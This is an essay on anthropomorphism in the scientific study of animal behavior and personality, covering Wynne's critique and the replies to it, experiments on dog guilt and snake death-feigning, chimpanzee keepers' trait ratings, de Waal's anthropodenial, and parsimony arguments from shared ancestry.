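Kennedy wrote mainly about scientists who were anthropomorphic by accident. Fifteen years later Wynne went after those who were anthropomorphic on purpose. Bekoff, the psychologist Gordon Burghardt and the primatologist Frans de Waal had each proposed a reformed anthropomorphism, in which researchers imagine themselves in an animal's place to come up with hypotheses and then test them. Wynne thinks no reform can help. His argument goes roughly like this:

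1. Reformed anthropomorphism still means projecting one's own mental life into an animal, so it is a form of mentalism, the practice of explaining behavior by inner states such as beliefs and feelings.
2. Mentalism can't be part of an objective science, because it appeals to causes outside the physical world and because mental states are private.
3. Calling a behavior by an everyday psychological name doesn't explain it.
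4. So anthropomorphism has no place in an objective science of animal behavior, however carefully people practice it.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that feelings are private. If only the dog has access to its feelings, two scientists who disagree about them have no way to check who is right. Watson made the same complaint about introspection, but the dog's case is harder because a dog can't be asked what it feels.

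Wynne would still let science do more than list movements. He accepts intervening variables, which are quantities that researchers derive from observed behavior, and says they are not intrinsically anthropomorphic. For example, a rat that has gone longer without food eats more, runs faster toward food and tolerates more bitterness. A single variable called hunger can connect all of these without anyone imagining how the rat feels. Wynne also approves of William Timberlake's "theromorphism", which means taking the animal's own viewpoint. A researcher studying a lioness would use what is known about her senses, physiology and behavior, rather than imagine themselves crouching in the grass.

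### The remorseful dog

Wynne's main example is a dog whose owner comes home to find something broken. The dog crouches or rolls onto its back, and the owner concludes that it is sorry. Darwin described the same posture and believed that dogs have "something very like a conscience".

Wynne objects that "remorse" explains nothing here, because nobody can use it to predict or control what the dog will do. He thinks the same is true when we say that a person feels remorse. He starts instead from two observations. Young puppies don't cringe near a damaged object until someone has scolded them over damage. And a sensitive dog may cringe when its owner comes home to something broken, even if the owner knows the dog didn't break it.

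From this he builds an explanation based on Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to one thing because it has regularly come before another. A dog cringes at a scolding without any training, because cringing is how dogs submit to a dominant individual. A broken vase means nothing to the dog at first, but after the owner has scolded it next to a few broken objects, a broken object is enough to make it cringe. The dog doesn't cringe while it is alone with the pieces, so Wynne suggests that the owner's return may act as an "occasion setter", a cue that determines whether another cue has its effect.

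Researchers could test this using blocking, a well-known feature of Pavlovian learning in which an animal that already has a reliable signal for an event learns little about a second signal that arrives with it. Suppose a dog has learned that a slammed door means a scolding. If the owner then slams the door and scolds the dog beside a torn cushion, a torn cushion on its own should hardly bother it later. Another species given the same training should adopt its own submissive posture and not a dog's. Wynne considers it a strength of his approach that tests like these could prove him wrong, and he says that "remorse" is not a testable hypothesis.

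But it is, as one of his own observations shows. If dogs cringe out of remorse, a dog that broke the vase should cringe more than one that did not. So when a dog cringes over something somebody else broke, that is evidence against remorse.

In *Disambiguating the "guilty look"* (2009), Alexandra Horowitz, a psychologist at Barnard College, tested this prediction under controlled conditions. She filmed 14 pet dogs over a series of trials and looked for the behaviors that owners had identified as the guilty look. The owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. Horowitz varied whether the dog had an opportunity to disobey and what the owner knew about it afterwards, so some owners scolded dogs that had not eaten the treat. This separated disobeying from being scolded, which usually go together at home.

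The dogs looked no guiltier when they had eaten the treat than when they hadn't. They looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, and scolding had a larger effect on the obedient dogs than on the disobedient ones. Horowitz concluded that the look is a response to cues from the owner and doesn't show that the dog understands it has done wrong.

Scientific American's *Do Dogs Feel Guilty?* points out that the guilty behaviors also appeared when owners did not scold, so scolding can't be the whole cause. With only fourteen dogs, the experiment could have missed a real but modest effect of guilt. It also tested whether the look is a sign of guilt, not whether dogs ever feel guilty, and a dog might feel guilty without showing it.

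Horowitz's experiment did not confirm Wynne's account either. Wynne expects any dog to cringe when scolded. His distinctive claim is that dogs learn to cringe at the broken vase itself, and the dogs in her experiment had no broken vase to react to. To test that claim, researchers would need to compare how dogs with and without a history of scolding behave beside something broken before the owner speaks. Her results do seriously weaken the ordinary owner's inference from a lowered head to a guilty conscience, and critics of anthropomorphism can fairly emphasize that.

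### The replies

The journal published several replies alongside Wynne's essay. Burghardt (2007), in *Critical Anthropomorphism, Uncritical Anthropocentrism, and Naïve Nominalism*, complained that Wynne had explained canine remorse with a story of his own and no data. He compared Wynne to B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviorist of the mid-twentieth century, who once gave a long explanation of the behavior of honeyguides, small birds that lead larger animals to food, based on a few second-hand anecdotes.

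Burghardt also applied the naming objection to behaviorist terms. He agreed that calling a response "guilt" doesn't explain it, but said that calling a vase a "conditioned stimulus" doesn't either. In both cases the name is only a starting point for further analysis. This is a good point, but the two names aren't equally useful. Researchers who use "conditioned stimulus" can draw on a century of experiments to decide what to try next, such as the test with the cushion. They have fewer experiments to draw on for "guilt", although Horowitz did design one based on it.

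Goodrich and Allen, in *Conditioned Anti-anthropomorphism*, argue that Wynne criticizes his opponents for something they don't do. They distinguish three uses of mental terms in the study of animals: to explain a behavior, to suggest hypotheses about its causes, and to identify a mental state that itself needs explaining. The naming objection applies only to the first use. Bekoff, Burghardt and de Waal use mental terms in the second and third ways, and would offer one as an explanation only after research had supported it.

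Goodrich and Allen reject both parts of the premise about mentalism. Many scientists think of mental states as brain states, so a mental explanation doesn't have to appeal to anything nonphysical. People did once take mental words to refer to something nonphysical, but discarding the words for that reason would be like refusing to talk about the function of the liver because people used to think God had designed it. Goodrich and Allen also point out that the argument from privacy would apply equally to humans, and would rule out much of human psychology as well as the claim that a dog feels remorse.

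In *Anthropomorphism and its Discontents*, Wynne accepts this last consequence. He thinks that anthropomorphizing a human brain is as unhelpful as anthropomorphizing an animal, and that it is people, rather than their brains, who "believe" or "interpret" things. Two years earlier, Peter Klopfer, a biologist at Duke University, had suggested in *Animal Cognition and the New Anthropomorphism* (2005) that recordings of brain activity now favored scientists who took animal minds seriously. Wynne's answer to such arguments is that brain activity correlates with everything people do. A scanner might pick up a distinctive pattern when somebody thinks of Campbell's tomato soup, but that wouldn't make "thinking of Campbell's soup" a basic unit of cognitive science.

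He replied to Burghardt that the dog example was only a hypothetical sketch, which he had used to avoid picking on a colleague's study. He invited anyone interested to help him run the experiment. Goodrich and Allen had also challenged him to look at real research, and he took up the three papers they named.

In one of these, Sarah Brosnan and de Waal (2003) reported that monkeys often refused a less attractive reward after seeing another monkey get a better one for the same effort. They interpreted this as evidence of a sense of fairness. Wynne said the monkeys refused just as often in a control condition where the better food was in view but there was no other monkey. If so, they may simply have been holding out for the better food.

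Alex Weir and Alex Kacelnik (2006) studied Betty, a New Caledonian crow who had learned to bend wire into hooks. They gave her strips of aluminum, and in two of three tasks she became better at bending or straightening the strips to reach food. They doubted that simple reward learning could explain this, because she learned quickly and because they suspected that a robot with only that kind of learning could not have done it. Wynne objected that most learning models have an adjustable learning rate, so fast learning can't refute them, and that a suspicion about what a robot could do is not evidence of how Betty learned. He also noted that she nearly always tried the unmodified strip first.

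The remaining paper described wild crows that made longer tools after their usual ones had failed to reach the bottom of a deep hole. Wynne did not think this paper was anthropomorphic at all, since it defined its terms well enough to test them.

Wynne's criticism of the fairness experiment is persuasive as he presents it, but it doesn't support his general conclusion. He asked what else monkeys with a sense of fairness should do, found that the results from the control didn't fit, and rejected the hypothesis. Scientists treat any hypothesis this way. The idea of fairness led to an experiment, and that experiment included the condition he used against the idea. He has shown that de Waal drew the wrong conclusion, perhaps because it was appealing, but not that the idea couldn't be studied objectively.

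By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Burghardt said that Wynne's account of the dog was itself an example of critical anthropomorphism, Burghardt's own method of using human perspective to form hypotheses and then testing them. Wynne replied that, if so, they disagreed only about names. He accepted that some mentalism is just a colorful way of talking, and objected only to mentalism that "hides causes inside imaginary structures" that nobody can tie to observable behavior. Trait words also need to be tied to observable behavior to avoid this objection.

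### Does it fight because it is aggressive?

The nominalist fallacy is the most serious problem that Wynne raises for animal personality research. If a keeper's only evidence that a chimpanzee is aggressive is that it fights, then "it fights because it is aggressive" is circular. The privacy premise matters less here, because anyone can observe a fight.

The keeper can get out of the circle in three ways, each with a different claim about what "aggressive" means.

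The most modest reply is to stop saying that the chimpanzee fights because it is aggressive. "Aggressive" then only summarizes what the chimpanzee has done and how it compares with others. A summary doesn't explain anything, so it can't be circular, but it can be wrong. If the chimpanzee had 30 fights last year and most of the others had five, it looks aggressive. But if 25 of the 30 took place in the week a new male arrived, the total mostly reflects that week, not how the chimpanzee usually behaves. The keeper needs to observe the animals on many occasions and compare those that faced similar circumstances.

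The number of occasions matters more than one might expect. Suppose observers count each chimpanzee's threats and fights for an hour, and then for another hour on a different day, and the two sets of counts correlate at only 0.2. Anyone might conclude that there is no lasting tendency to summarize. But chance events tend to cancel out in an average. The standard formula for the reliability of an average over *k* comparable hours, where *r* is the correlation between single hours, is

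reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* at 0.2 and 20 hours of watching, this comes to 4/4.8, or about 0.83, which is the correlation we should expect between two 20-hour averages. We can therefore learn quite a lot about a chimpanzee from 20 hours of watching, even though we learn very little from a single hour.

A keeper might make the stronger claim that calling a chimpanzee "aggressive" predicts what it will do in situations nobody has yet seen it in. Suppose the keeper scores every animal from its fights at feeding time, and the group later meets an unfamiliar chimpanzee through a mesh. If the high scorers threaten the stranger more, the label has helped predict behavior that wasn't used to assign it. Fights over food and threats to a stranger could have been unrelated.

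For this to count, the keeper has to finish the scores before the new test, and somebody who doesn't know the scores should record the results. The test also has to involve a new kind of situation. Predicting next month's fights over food from this month's shows that a habit lasts, but "fights over food" would describe that habit better than "aggressive". The scores should also improve on predictions from the animals' age, sex and size alone, since large males might threaten strangers whatever their character. Moderate correlations between ratings and recorded behavior, like those at Bastrop, are evidence of this general kind, although the behavior there was recorded before the ratings.

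A trait that passes meets the standard that Wynne said remorse failed, the power to predict or control behavior. It also closely resembles the intervening variables he accepts, because it is a single quantity, inferred from behavior, that connects several kinds of behavior. But a trait can predict behavior without explaining it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it.

The most ambitious claim is that aggressiveness is a disposition, a lasting state of the animal that makes it fight more readily than others would in the same circumstances. Nobody yet knows what that state consists of, but people often attribute dispositions to objects without knowing what underlies them. Long before chemists could explain why, people knew that sugar dissolves in water and sand doesn't, and they were right to think that something about the sugar made the difference.

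Understood this way, "it fights because it is aggressive" does have some content. It means that the cause is something lasting about this chimpanzee, and it rules out other explanations, for example that its neighbors keep provoking it or that there isn't enough food. The keeper could check by moving it to a calmer group with plenty to eat. But the explanation is very thin, and a keeper who accepts it must also accept that there is something more to find. In Goodrich and Allen's terms, the trait has become a target of explanation.

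To back up the claim, researchers would have to find something about the animal that they can measure without counting fights, such as a hormone level or a feature of its brain. They would have to show that chimpanzees that differ in it also differ in how readily they fight, and ideally that changing it changes the various aggressive behaviors together. If they instead found that one animal fights because of its hormones and another because of how it grew up, "aggressive" would be a label for several different things, though it could still summarize the animals' behavior well and even predict it.

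Suppose our chimpanzee has had a rotten tooth for years. It fights over food, threatens strangers and snaps at its keepers, and its ratings barely change from year to year. Then a vet pulls the tooth and the fighting stops. The word "aggressive" summarized and predicted the chimpanzee's behavior accurately but didn't name its cause, and anyone who thought it did would have left the tooth untreated.

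## Critical anthropomorphism as a source of testable hypotheses

Donald Hebb's *Emotion In Man And Animal* (1946) reports that staff at the Yerkes Laboratories of Primate Biology spent two years trying to describe chimpanzees without any human psychology. They set up a formal experiment to record what the adult chimpanzees did, hoping to find objective differences in temperament between them. They ended up with an almost endless list of separate acts in which they could find no order.

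When the staff allowed themselves words like "friendly", "shy" and "quick-tempered", they could describe an animal quickly. According to Hebb, newcomers could handle the chimpanzees safely only with these descriptions. He concluded that people who used the words were tracking some relationship between acts that the list had left out, whatever the words might seem to imply about a chimpanzee's consciousness.

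To find that relationship, Hebb went through the laboratory's diaries and records on 30 chimpanzees. Staff had watched nearly all of them daily for six to 19 years. He found that people rarely named an emotion without comparing what the animal was doing with what it did at other times. For example, they called a chimpanzee shy for backing away from a stranger only if it did not back away from people it knew. If it avoided everybody, they called it nervous or afraid of people, although a list of its acts would include "backed away" in either case.

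Two chimpanzees, Bimba and Pati, both attacked people. The staff thought that Bimba was friendly but quick-tempered and that Pati hated humans. They also believed that Bimba attacked openly after some provocation, while Pati attacked by stealth. When they started keeping records, they found that Bimba attacked without cause more often than Pati did (though people gave her more chances), and that she fairly often lured someone within reach by seeming friendly. The staff were right that the two animals differed, but wrong that the difference showed in their attacks. It showed in how they behaved the rest of the time, when Bimba sought out petting and Pati hardly ever tried to be friendly.

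The caretakers also usually declined to name an emotion. They had known a chimpanzee called Kambi as long as they had known Bimba, but most of them refused to explain Kambi's occasional attacks and simply called her a "screw-ball". If they had seen human feelings everywhere, they would have named one to explain Kambi's attacks.

Hebb gives no count of injuries, so readers have to take his word that the descriptions kept newcomers safe. The failure of one recording scheme also doesn't show that every such scheme must fail. The Yerkes records might have made more sense if someone had known which acts to add together, and the human words may have been useful mainly because people could tell from them which acts those were.

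Hebb wanted to start from these intuitive descriptions and then find out what behavior they rested on. He did this with Soda, a chimpanzee that saw a series of frightening objects in a box. She eventually stopped shrinking from most of them. When the box opened, she took her food, moved about ten feet away and sat watching the infants next door. She might have been bored, but Hebb thought she was afraid. Twice, somebody accidentally dropped the lid, and each time Soda jumped back, although similar noises startled her less at other times. A frightened animal should startle more easily than a bored one, so these accidents were a small test of Hebb's guess.

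### The snake that plays dead

Burghardt made this way of working an explicit method. He spent 1976–77 at Rockefeller University with Donald Griffin, a zoologist who had confirmed that bats navigate by echolocation and was now arguing that many animals are conscious. Burghardt thought Griffin had not looked closely enough at why the nineteenth-century study of animal minds declined. In 1985 he criticized that period's loose mentalism and proposed critical anthropomorphism as a way to keep what was valuable in it.

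A researcher using critical anthropomorphism first learns about the species' senses, physiology and way of life. The researcher then asks what they would do in the animal's situation, given what it can perceive and what it needs. The answer is only a guess, and it must lead to a prediction of what the animal will do under conditions the researcher can arrange. The researcher then tests the prediction with an experiment whose result other people can check.

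Burghardt is relaxed about where hypotheses come from. His 1991 definition, quoted in *Crotalomorphism* (Rivas and Burghardt, 2002), includes intuitions and feelings alongside natural history and mathematical models. He expects testing to eliminate the bad hypotheses, and he told Wynne to criticize the science people do rather than how they come up with hypotheses.

One of his own cases is the Eastern hognose snake. The review *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* (2025) describes how a threatened hognose first bluffs by raising its head, flattening its neck and hissing. If the predator touches it, the snake writhes violently, defecates and may bite itself. Then it rolls over and lies still with its mouth open and bleeding, its tongue out, and no sign of breathing.

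A person pretending to be dead would want to know whether the attacker had left, and would be especially careful not to move while it was looking. If the snake is keeping watch in the same way, it should take longer to recover when a threat is close and facing it. Experimenters had found a similar effect in chicks, which stayed motionless for longer when held down near a stuffed hawk. Covering the hawk's eyes shortened the effect.

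In a 1988 study, Burghardt and Greene tested six 13-day-old hognose snakes. One researcher made each snake play dead by leaning over it, touching it, stroking it and, if necessary, picking it up and shaking it. They then timed how long the snake took to crawl away. The snakes took longer when a stuffed screech owl was present. In a second experiment, they took longest when a person stared at them from a meter away, less time when the person stood in the same place but looked away, and least when the person was out of sight.

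Six snakes is a very small sample, but the guess predicted these results, and they would be surprising if the snakes had fainted and recovered after a fixed time.

According to the review, Burghardt also made the bolder proposal that the snake plays dead because it wants the predator to believe it is dead. The experiments don't support this. A snake that treated a pair of eyes as a sign of danger would behave the same way without having any idea what an owl believes. The owl and the stare affected only how long the snakes stayed still and how they recovered, not the writhing that makes the display look like acting. It also isn't clear that the acting helps the snake survive. The review found only one published encounter, in which a kingsnake ate the hognose while it was playing dead. Ducks simply go still when a fox seizes them, and in one study 29 of 50 captured ducks survived.

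The case also doesn't show that anyone needed to imagine being a snake, because a researcher who had read about the chicks could have made the same prediction. To show that critical anthropomorphism is a particularly good source of hypotheses, its defenders would have to compare people who use it with people who don't, and see whose hypotheses survive testing more often. Burghardt appeals to history instead: he thinks the most important insights into animal behavior came from people who refused to be bound by the mechanistic views of their day.

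### Forgetting that the animal is different

A better reason to consider the animal's point of view, Burghardt argues, is that researchers who avoid human words still have a human perspective. Rivas and Burghardt call the resulting mistake "anthropomorphism by omission", the failure to consider that another species perceives a different world from ours.

They illustrate it with a story about a rattlesnake, which can sense body heat, watching a biologist who is studying a lizard. The lizard changes color to match its background, and the biologist concludes that it is hiding from predators. Then the biologist notices the rattlesnake, and fright drains the blood from their skin. The rattlesnake senses the biologist fading into the cooler background and concludes, much as the biologist did about the lizard, that humans camouflage themselves against predators that sense heat.

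Rivas and Burghardt also give real examples. Male fruit flies flap their wings during courtship. Researchers who thought the sound attracted females clipped some males' wings to silence them, but the clipped males mated more successfully than the others. A reviewer suggested that the light stumps might vibrate faster, and that females respond to the vibration. The researchers hadn't thought of this because they were far too heavy to feel the vibration themselves.

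Another study tested whether female cockroaches prefer the sons of dominant males, and it depended on keeping the young males isolated from adults. Rivas and Burghardt suspect that the cockroaches could still smell each other. This is speculation, since they didn't know how the boxes were arranged. But even though a behaviorist would accept "isolated" as a neutral word, the males may have been isolated only by human standards.

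This mistake matters for research on traits, even if some people would call it an uncontrolled variable and Rivas and Burghardt are certainly stretching the word "anthropomorphism". Suppose a shelter measures boldness by putting a bright red bucket in each dog's pen, and the bucket has spent a year in the shed where the dogs sleep. It looks new to the staff but smells familiar to the dogs, so even a timid dog may walk up to it. Replacing "bold" with "quick to approach a novel object" would not fix the problem, because the bucket is not novel to the dogs.

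Wynne preferred William Timberlake's theromorphism to critical anthropomorphism, and Burghardt challenged him to name an essential difference between them. In *Anthropomorphism Revisited*, Timberlake (2007) agrees that both approaches center on the animal. But he wants researchers to build an explicit model of what a species senses, how it moves and what motivates it, and to attribute to an animal only what the model supports.

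His work on rats shows why. Psychologists often test rats in a maze with arms that extend from the center like spokes, with food at the end of each. Someone who imagined being in the maze would probably think that rats search it efficiently because of the food. Timberlake and his colleagues varied the maze and the procedure, and found that rats still searched efficiently without food at the ends. It seemed more important that the arms were evenly spaced and had edges the rats could touch with their whiskers. People are unlikely to think of this because they don't have whiskers.

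Burghardt would want researchers to consider the whiskers too. He and Timberlake differ mostly on how early researchers should restrain their imagination. Burghardt relies on the test to catch a bad guess, while Timberlake wants a model that stops researchers from making it. Timberlake's approach is safer, but he admits that such a model takes a lot of work.

He also thinks that people who freely attribute intentions and emotions to animals should count their misses and false alarms as well as their hits. Suppose a keeper warns colleagues about an irritable chimpanzee on 40 days out of 100. It attacks someone on ten days, and the keeper gave a warning on eight of them. Then

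hit rate = 8 / 10 = 0.80

false alarm rate = 32 / 90 ≈ 0.36

A keeper who gave the same number of warnings at random would score about 0.40 on both, so this keeper knows something about the chimpanzee. But an attack followed only one warning in five, and a keeper who remembers the eight successes may not realize that. Hebb gives no such figures for the staff at Yerkes.

### What keepers know

Andrews believes research on animal minds should begin with what she calls folk expertise, the practical knowledge that keepers, parents and fieldworkers have of the individuals they know well. At an orangutan rehabilitation center, she met a young male named Jovan who sucked his thumb to disarm whoever was working with him, then grabbed a pen or a backpack and ran. Newcomers fell for it, but caregivers who knew Jovan protected their belongings when he started sucking his thumb.

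Researchers who don't know how a species normally behaves can also underestimate its abilities. In early experiments, gorillas did not seem to recognize themselves in mirrors, although chimpanzees and orangutans did. But gorillas avoid the gaze of strangers, and there were strangers in the room. The reflection may have looked like another stranger. When researchers changed the test to allow for this, gorillas recognized themselves.

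Andrews considers animal personality research a successful example of starting from folk expertise. She compares it to the assessment of people who can't speak for themselves. Psychologists ask parents and teachers to fill in a checklist about a toddler's behavior, and they use similar forms for elderly patients with dementia. They treat the answers as raw data and judge the form by whether it leads to accurate new predictions. Researchers use keepers' answers about apes in the same way. Ratings of chimpanzees produced six personality dimensions, while ratings of orangutans produced five, one of which combined openness with conscientiousness. This difference suggests that keepers aren't just applying a human pattern to each species.

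The comparison with patients is helpful up to a point, but psychologists can test a questionnaire on people who can describe themselves and see whether their relatives' answers match their own. Nobody can do this with chimpanzees, so researchers have to rely more on comparing the ratings with behavior.

Andrews also considers the objection that keepers might have made up an animal's personality together. Keepers talk to each other about their animals, and over the years they may settle on a story in which one orangutan is the group's policeman. On a researcher's questionnaire, they may then rate the character in the story rather than the orangutan itself. Their ratings would agree closely even if the orangutan had no such personality.

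She thinks this is unlikely, because keepers tell these stories to help them predict what an animal will do. They call an orangutan a policeman because he steps into unfair fights to protect the weaker side, and they may rely on this when deciding whether to step in themselves. If he stopped, they would presumably soon find out. Researchers also collect ratings from separate groups of people, who are less likely to share a story.

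Usefulness is a real but imprecise test of a story. The Yerkes staff's story about Bimba and Pati was useful even though part of it was false. Their daily work would probably never have corrected the mistake, since people have to be careful around a chimpanzee that bites, whether it does so openly or by stealth. Believing a story can also keep people from discovering that it is wrong. If everyone avoids Pati because they believe she hates humans, she has few chances to be friendly. Comparing several zoos would expose a local legend, but not a belief that keepers everywhere share, such as that curious animals are playful. Detecting a shared belief requires statistical tests of the ratings.

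### When the test uses the same words

Burghardt's reply to the critics depends on keeping the source of a hypothesis separate from its test. This is easy in the hognose case because the test measured how many seconds a snake took to crawl away, and someone who thought snakes were machines could have timed that too.

Hypotheses are harder to test with a trait questionnaire. Suppose keepers have the impression that some chimpanzees are more considerate than others, and a researcher tests this by asking them to rate each chimpanzee on "considerate". The keepers' impressions are then both the source of the hypothesis and the evidence for it. Neither agreement between raters nor factor analysis solves this problem, because both use the same impressions.

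Researchers can get around this problem by comparing the ratings with behavior that other people recorded, as they did at Bastrop. Those observers also have to interpret what they see, for instance when they decide whether two animals are playing or fighting. But that judgment is much narrower than deciding whether an animal is considerate, and a colleague can check it on film. So Burghardt's reply works for traits that have passed a test like this, but critics can fairly say that the others haven't been tested yet.

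Dacey, in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, gives another reason to worry about the test. He treats anthropomorphism as an unconscious habit of interpreting animals as we would people, which is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. It can influence how scientists design experiments, collect data and choose between explanations, as well as which hypotheses they think of, and being an expert isn't enough to prevent it.

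Dacey's example of a wrong answer comes from a 1961 photograph of Ham, a chimpanzee on his way to the capsule that would carry him into space. Ham is grinning, and people tend to think he looks excited or proud, but in chimpanzees this expression is known as a fear grin. Anyone who thinks Ham is happy has misread him without overestimating his intelligence. Fear doesn't take less intelligence than happiness, so Morgan's canon wouldn't help here.

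Anthropomorphism can also lead people to underestimate animal minds. Dacey cites evidence that people attribute conscious states more readily to animals that move at about human speed, so they may well underestimate slower ones, such as tortoises.

Dacey looks to experiments on racial bias for ways to control anthropomorphism. In one task, people briefly saw a black or a white face and then had to decide whether a picture showed a tool or a weapon. Those told to avoid using race made more biased errors than those given no such instruction. In another study, participants who planned to think "safe" whenever they saw a black face showed less bias, while those who planned to think "accurate" did not. Dacey infers that warning scientists against anthropomorphism may do little good, and could even make it worse. He suggests giving them checklists of alternative explanations and known errors. Snap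 judgments about pictures are very different from research that takes months or years, and Dacey accepts that his suggestions need testing.

Questionnaires about apes already contain such reminders. King's definition of a "fearful" chimpanzee includes grimacing, which should help raters avoid mistaking bared teeth for a smile.

Although a definition can correct how people apply a human word, it can't help with a trait that humans have no word for. Williams, Brosnan and Clay, in *Anthropomorphism in Comparative Affective Science*, discuss the concern that critical anthropomorphism makes humans the model for every other species. They point out that bats have eyes and move around much as sighted animals do, so people reasoning from their own case would assume that bats navigate by sight and might never look for sonar. King's questionnaire has a similar limitation, because adjectives borrowed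 from human psychology were unlikely to reveal traits that only chimpanzees have.

The Yerkes staff may have seen a disposition that human trait words don't capture in a chimpanzee called Shorty. He often became violent when someone approached, and might scratch or bite, but he calmed down almost at once if the person let him examine their skin or clothing. After two years, nobody was willing to name his attitude. A form made up of human trait words might have recorded him as fairly aggressive and fairly friendly, but a newcomer who read those scores would not have known how to calm him.

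## Anthropodenial and the argument from shared ancestry

Burghardt lets researchers start from a human point of view, but he gives humanlike explanations no advantage once testing begins. The primatologist Frans de Waal thought these explanations should have an advantage when the animal is an ape, because apes are our close relatives.

In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, de Waal (1997) noted that we have a word for making animals seem too human but none for the opposite mistake. He proposed "anthropodenial", meaning blindness to humanlike characteristics in other animals or to animal-like ones in ourselves. People can therefore commit it while talking only about humans, for example by insisting that our politics has nothing in common with the alliances and power struggles of chimpanzees. De Waal also saw it in zoo visitors, who laugh, hoot and scratch themselves in front of the monkeys but rarely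 laugh at giraffes. He attributed the laughter to nervousness about the resemblance, but this is only a guess, since visitors may simply find monkeys funny.

### Georgia and Binti Jua

Georgia was an adult chimpanzee at the Yerkes primate center, where de Waal worked. When she saw visitors coming, she often hurried to a tap, filled her mouth with water and went back to mingle with the other chimpanzees. If necessary, she waited for minutes with her lips closed until the visitors were close enough to spray. Once, when she was sneaking up on de Waal, he looked her in the eye, pointed at her and told her in Dutch that he had seen her. She stepped back, let some of the water dribble out and swallowed the rest.

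De Waal describes Georgia as mischievous, and thinks she sensed that he knew what she was up to. A behaviorist would say that she kept spraying people because their surprise rewarded her. De Waal objects that nobody settles for this explanation when a person plays the same trick.

The story supports some parts of this description better than others. She couldn't use a mouthful of water until the visitors arrived, so her waiting suggests she expected them to come closer. But she may have backed off because people who stared and pointed had been hard to surprise before, not because she thought about what de Waal knew. The reward doesn't rule out mischief, since people also play tricks because they enjoy the reaction.

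De Waal's other main case made the news in the summer of 1996, when a three-year-old boy fell 20 feet into the primate exhibit at Chicago's Brookfield Zoo. An eight-year-old gorilla called Binti Jua picked him up, sat down on a log with him in her lap and patted his back. Then she carried him to a door and laid him down. Politicians praised her compassion, but some scientists were more cautious. People had raised her and taught her how to be a mother using a stuffed animal, so these scientists thought her behavior might just be a confused maternal instinct.

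De Waal answers that such an intelligent animal would hardly mistake a blond boy in sneakers for a young gorilla, especially with her own 17-month-old on her back. He adds that apes often look after each other. Chimpanzees put an arm around the victim of an attack, and bonobos at a zoo have taken newcomers by the hand and led them through the corridors. He also points out a double standard. If someone who grew up around a kennel rescued a dog that had been hit by a car, nobody would use their childhood as evidence that they didn't care about the dog.

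This is a good answer to the idea that Binti Jua was confused, but a weaker one to the idea that her training explains the rescue. Practice with a stuffed animal could have taught her to pick up and carry something small and limp, even if she knew the boy was not a gorilla. To find out, researchers would have to compare how gorillas with and without such training treat an unfamiliar youngster in trouble. If only the trained gorillas helped, de Waal could still say that the training had taught them to care. Whatever her motive, one rescue is too little evidence of a lasting trait such as kindness.

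### The argument

The two cases illustrate a general argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived only a few million years ago.
2. In similar situations, they often behave alike.
3. If the same mental process causes the behavior in both species, they could both have inherited it. If different processes cause it, at least one lineage must have changed since the split.
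4. The simplest explanation is therefore that the process is the same, and anyone who denies this is assuming a large change that they haven't explained.

Critics who appeal to simplicity against anthropomorphism usually want to attribute as few mental abilities to an animal as possible. De Waal instead wants to assume as few evolutionary changes as possible, which he calls "evolutionary parsimony". Altman (2015) doubts that this approach is really parsimonious, because it commits us to more cognitive processes that nobody can verify. That objection holds if we consider the chimpanzee alone, but a critic who explains rescues by humans as sympathy and rescues by gorillas as something else needs two explanations, while de Waal needs only one.

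In 1997, de Waal said there was no simple answer to whether we should risk overestimating animals or underestimating them. He took a firmer position in *Anthropomorphism and Anthropodenial* (1999), concluding that we should adopt "cognitive similarity as the default position" for humans and their close relatives, which would make anthropomorphism "a virtual nonissue" (quoted in Andrews and Huss, *Assumptions in animal cognition research*). *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, an opinion piece in The Scientist on his later work, criticizes him for treating the continuity between human and animal minds as a fact to illustrate rather than a hypothesis to test. A default is less dogmatic than that because evidence can overturn it, but it requires evidence only from those who deny the similarity.

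De Waal says the argument weakens as species become more distant from us, partly because their senses differ from ours. A star-nosed mole feels its way through mud with 22 tentacles around its nostrils, and we can barely imagine what that is like. An ape's senses are essentially the same as ours, so he thinks we can't dismiss anthropomorphism about apes by saying we don't know how they perceive the world.

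He also expects observers to know the species. Someone who has never worked with primates might think a grinning rhesus monkey is delighted, but rhesus monkeys bare their teeth in submission when they are intimidated. A chimpanzee that runs toward another with loud grunts may look aggressive when it is only greeting a friend.

The grin is a bigger problem for de Waal than he suggests. Monkeys and people are fairly close relatives, yet they make a similar face for different reasons, which we shouldn't expect if his argument is right. He could reply that the two behaviors are alike only if we ignore when they occur. A smiling person often approaches somebody, whereas a monkey grins at an animal that threatens it. This reply is reasonable, but it means researchers must compare the circumstances of a behavior, and what happens next, before they can say that two species act alike.

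### Counting changes on a family tree

Sober examines the argument with cladistic parsimony. Biologists use this method to reconstruct evolutionary history, preferring the history that requires the fewest changes to produce the species we see today.

Take a tree of four living species. Humans and chimpanzees are each other's closest relatives here, gorillas branched off before those two separated, and orangutans branched off earlier still. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees have a certain personality dimension, that gorillas and orangutans lack it, and that the distant ancestor of all four lacked it too. If humans and chimpanzees inherited it from their common ancestor, it evolved once. If each gained it separately, it evolved twice:

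inherited = 1 gain = 1 change

gained separately = 1 gain + 1 gain = 2 changes

The count favors inheritance. But now suppose that humans and orangutans have the dimension, and chimpanzees and gorillas lack it. For humans and orangutans to have inherited it, the ancestor of all four species must have gained it, and then chimpanzees and gorillas must each have lost it:

inherited = 1 gain + 2 losses = 3 changes

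gained separately = 1 gain + 1 gain = 2 changes

This time the count favors separate origins, so parsimony gives us no reason to think that the dimension has the same cause in both species. Sober makes the same point about ants that biologists call "slave-making". People have kept slaves too, but the two behaviors don't come from a common ancestor, so parsimony is no reason to think they have the same psychological causes. The argument also loses its force if researchers find that two species use different brain mechanisms to produce the same behavior.

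Even when the count favors a shared cause, it doesn't establish how confident we should be. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, agrees that anthropomorphic hypotheses about chimpanzees are more parsimonious in this sense, but calls de Waal's inference that they are therefore "more probable" dubious. He accepts the more modest claim that if humans have a trait, that raises the probability that chimpanzees have it too. This follows if a species is more likely to have a trait when its ancestor had it, and if lineages evolve independently after they split.

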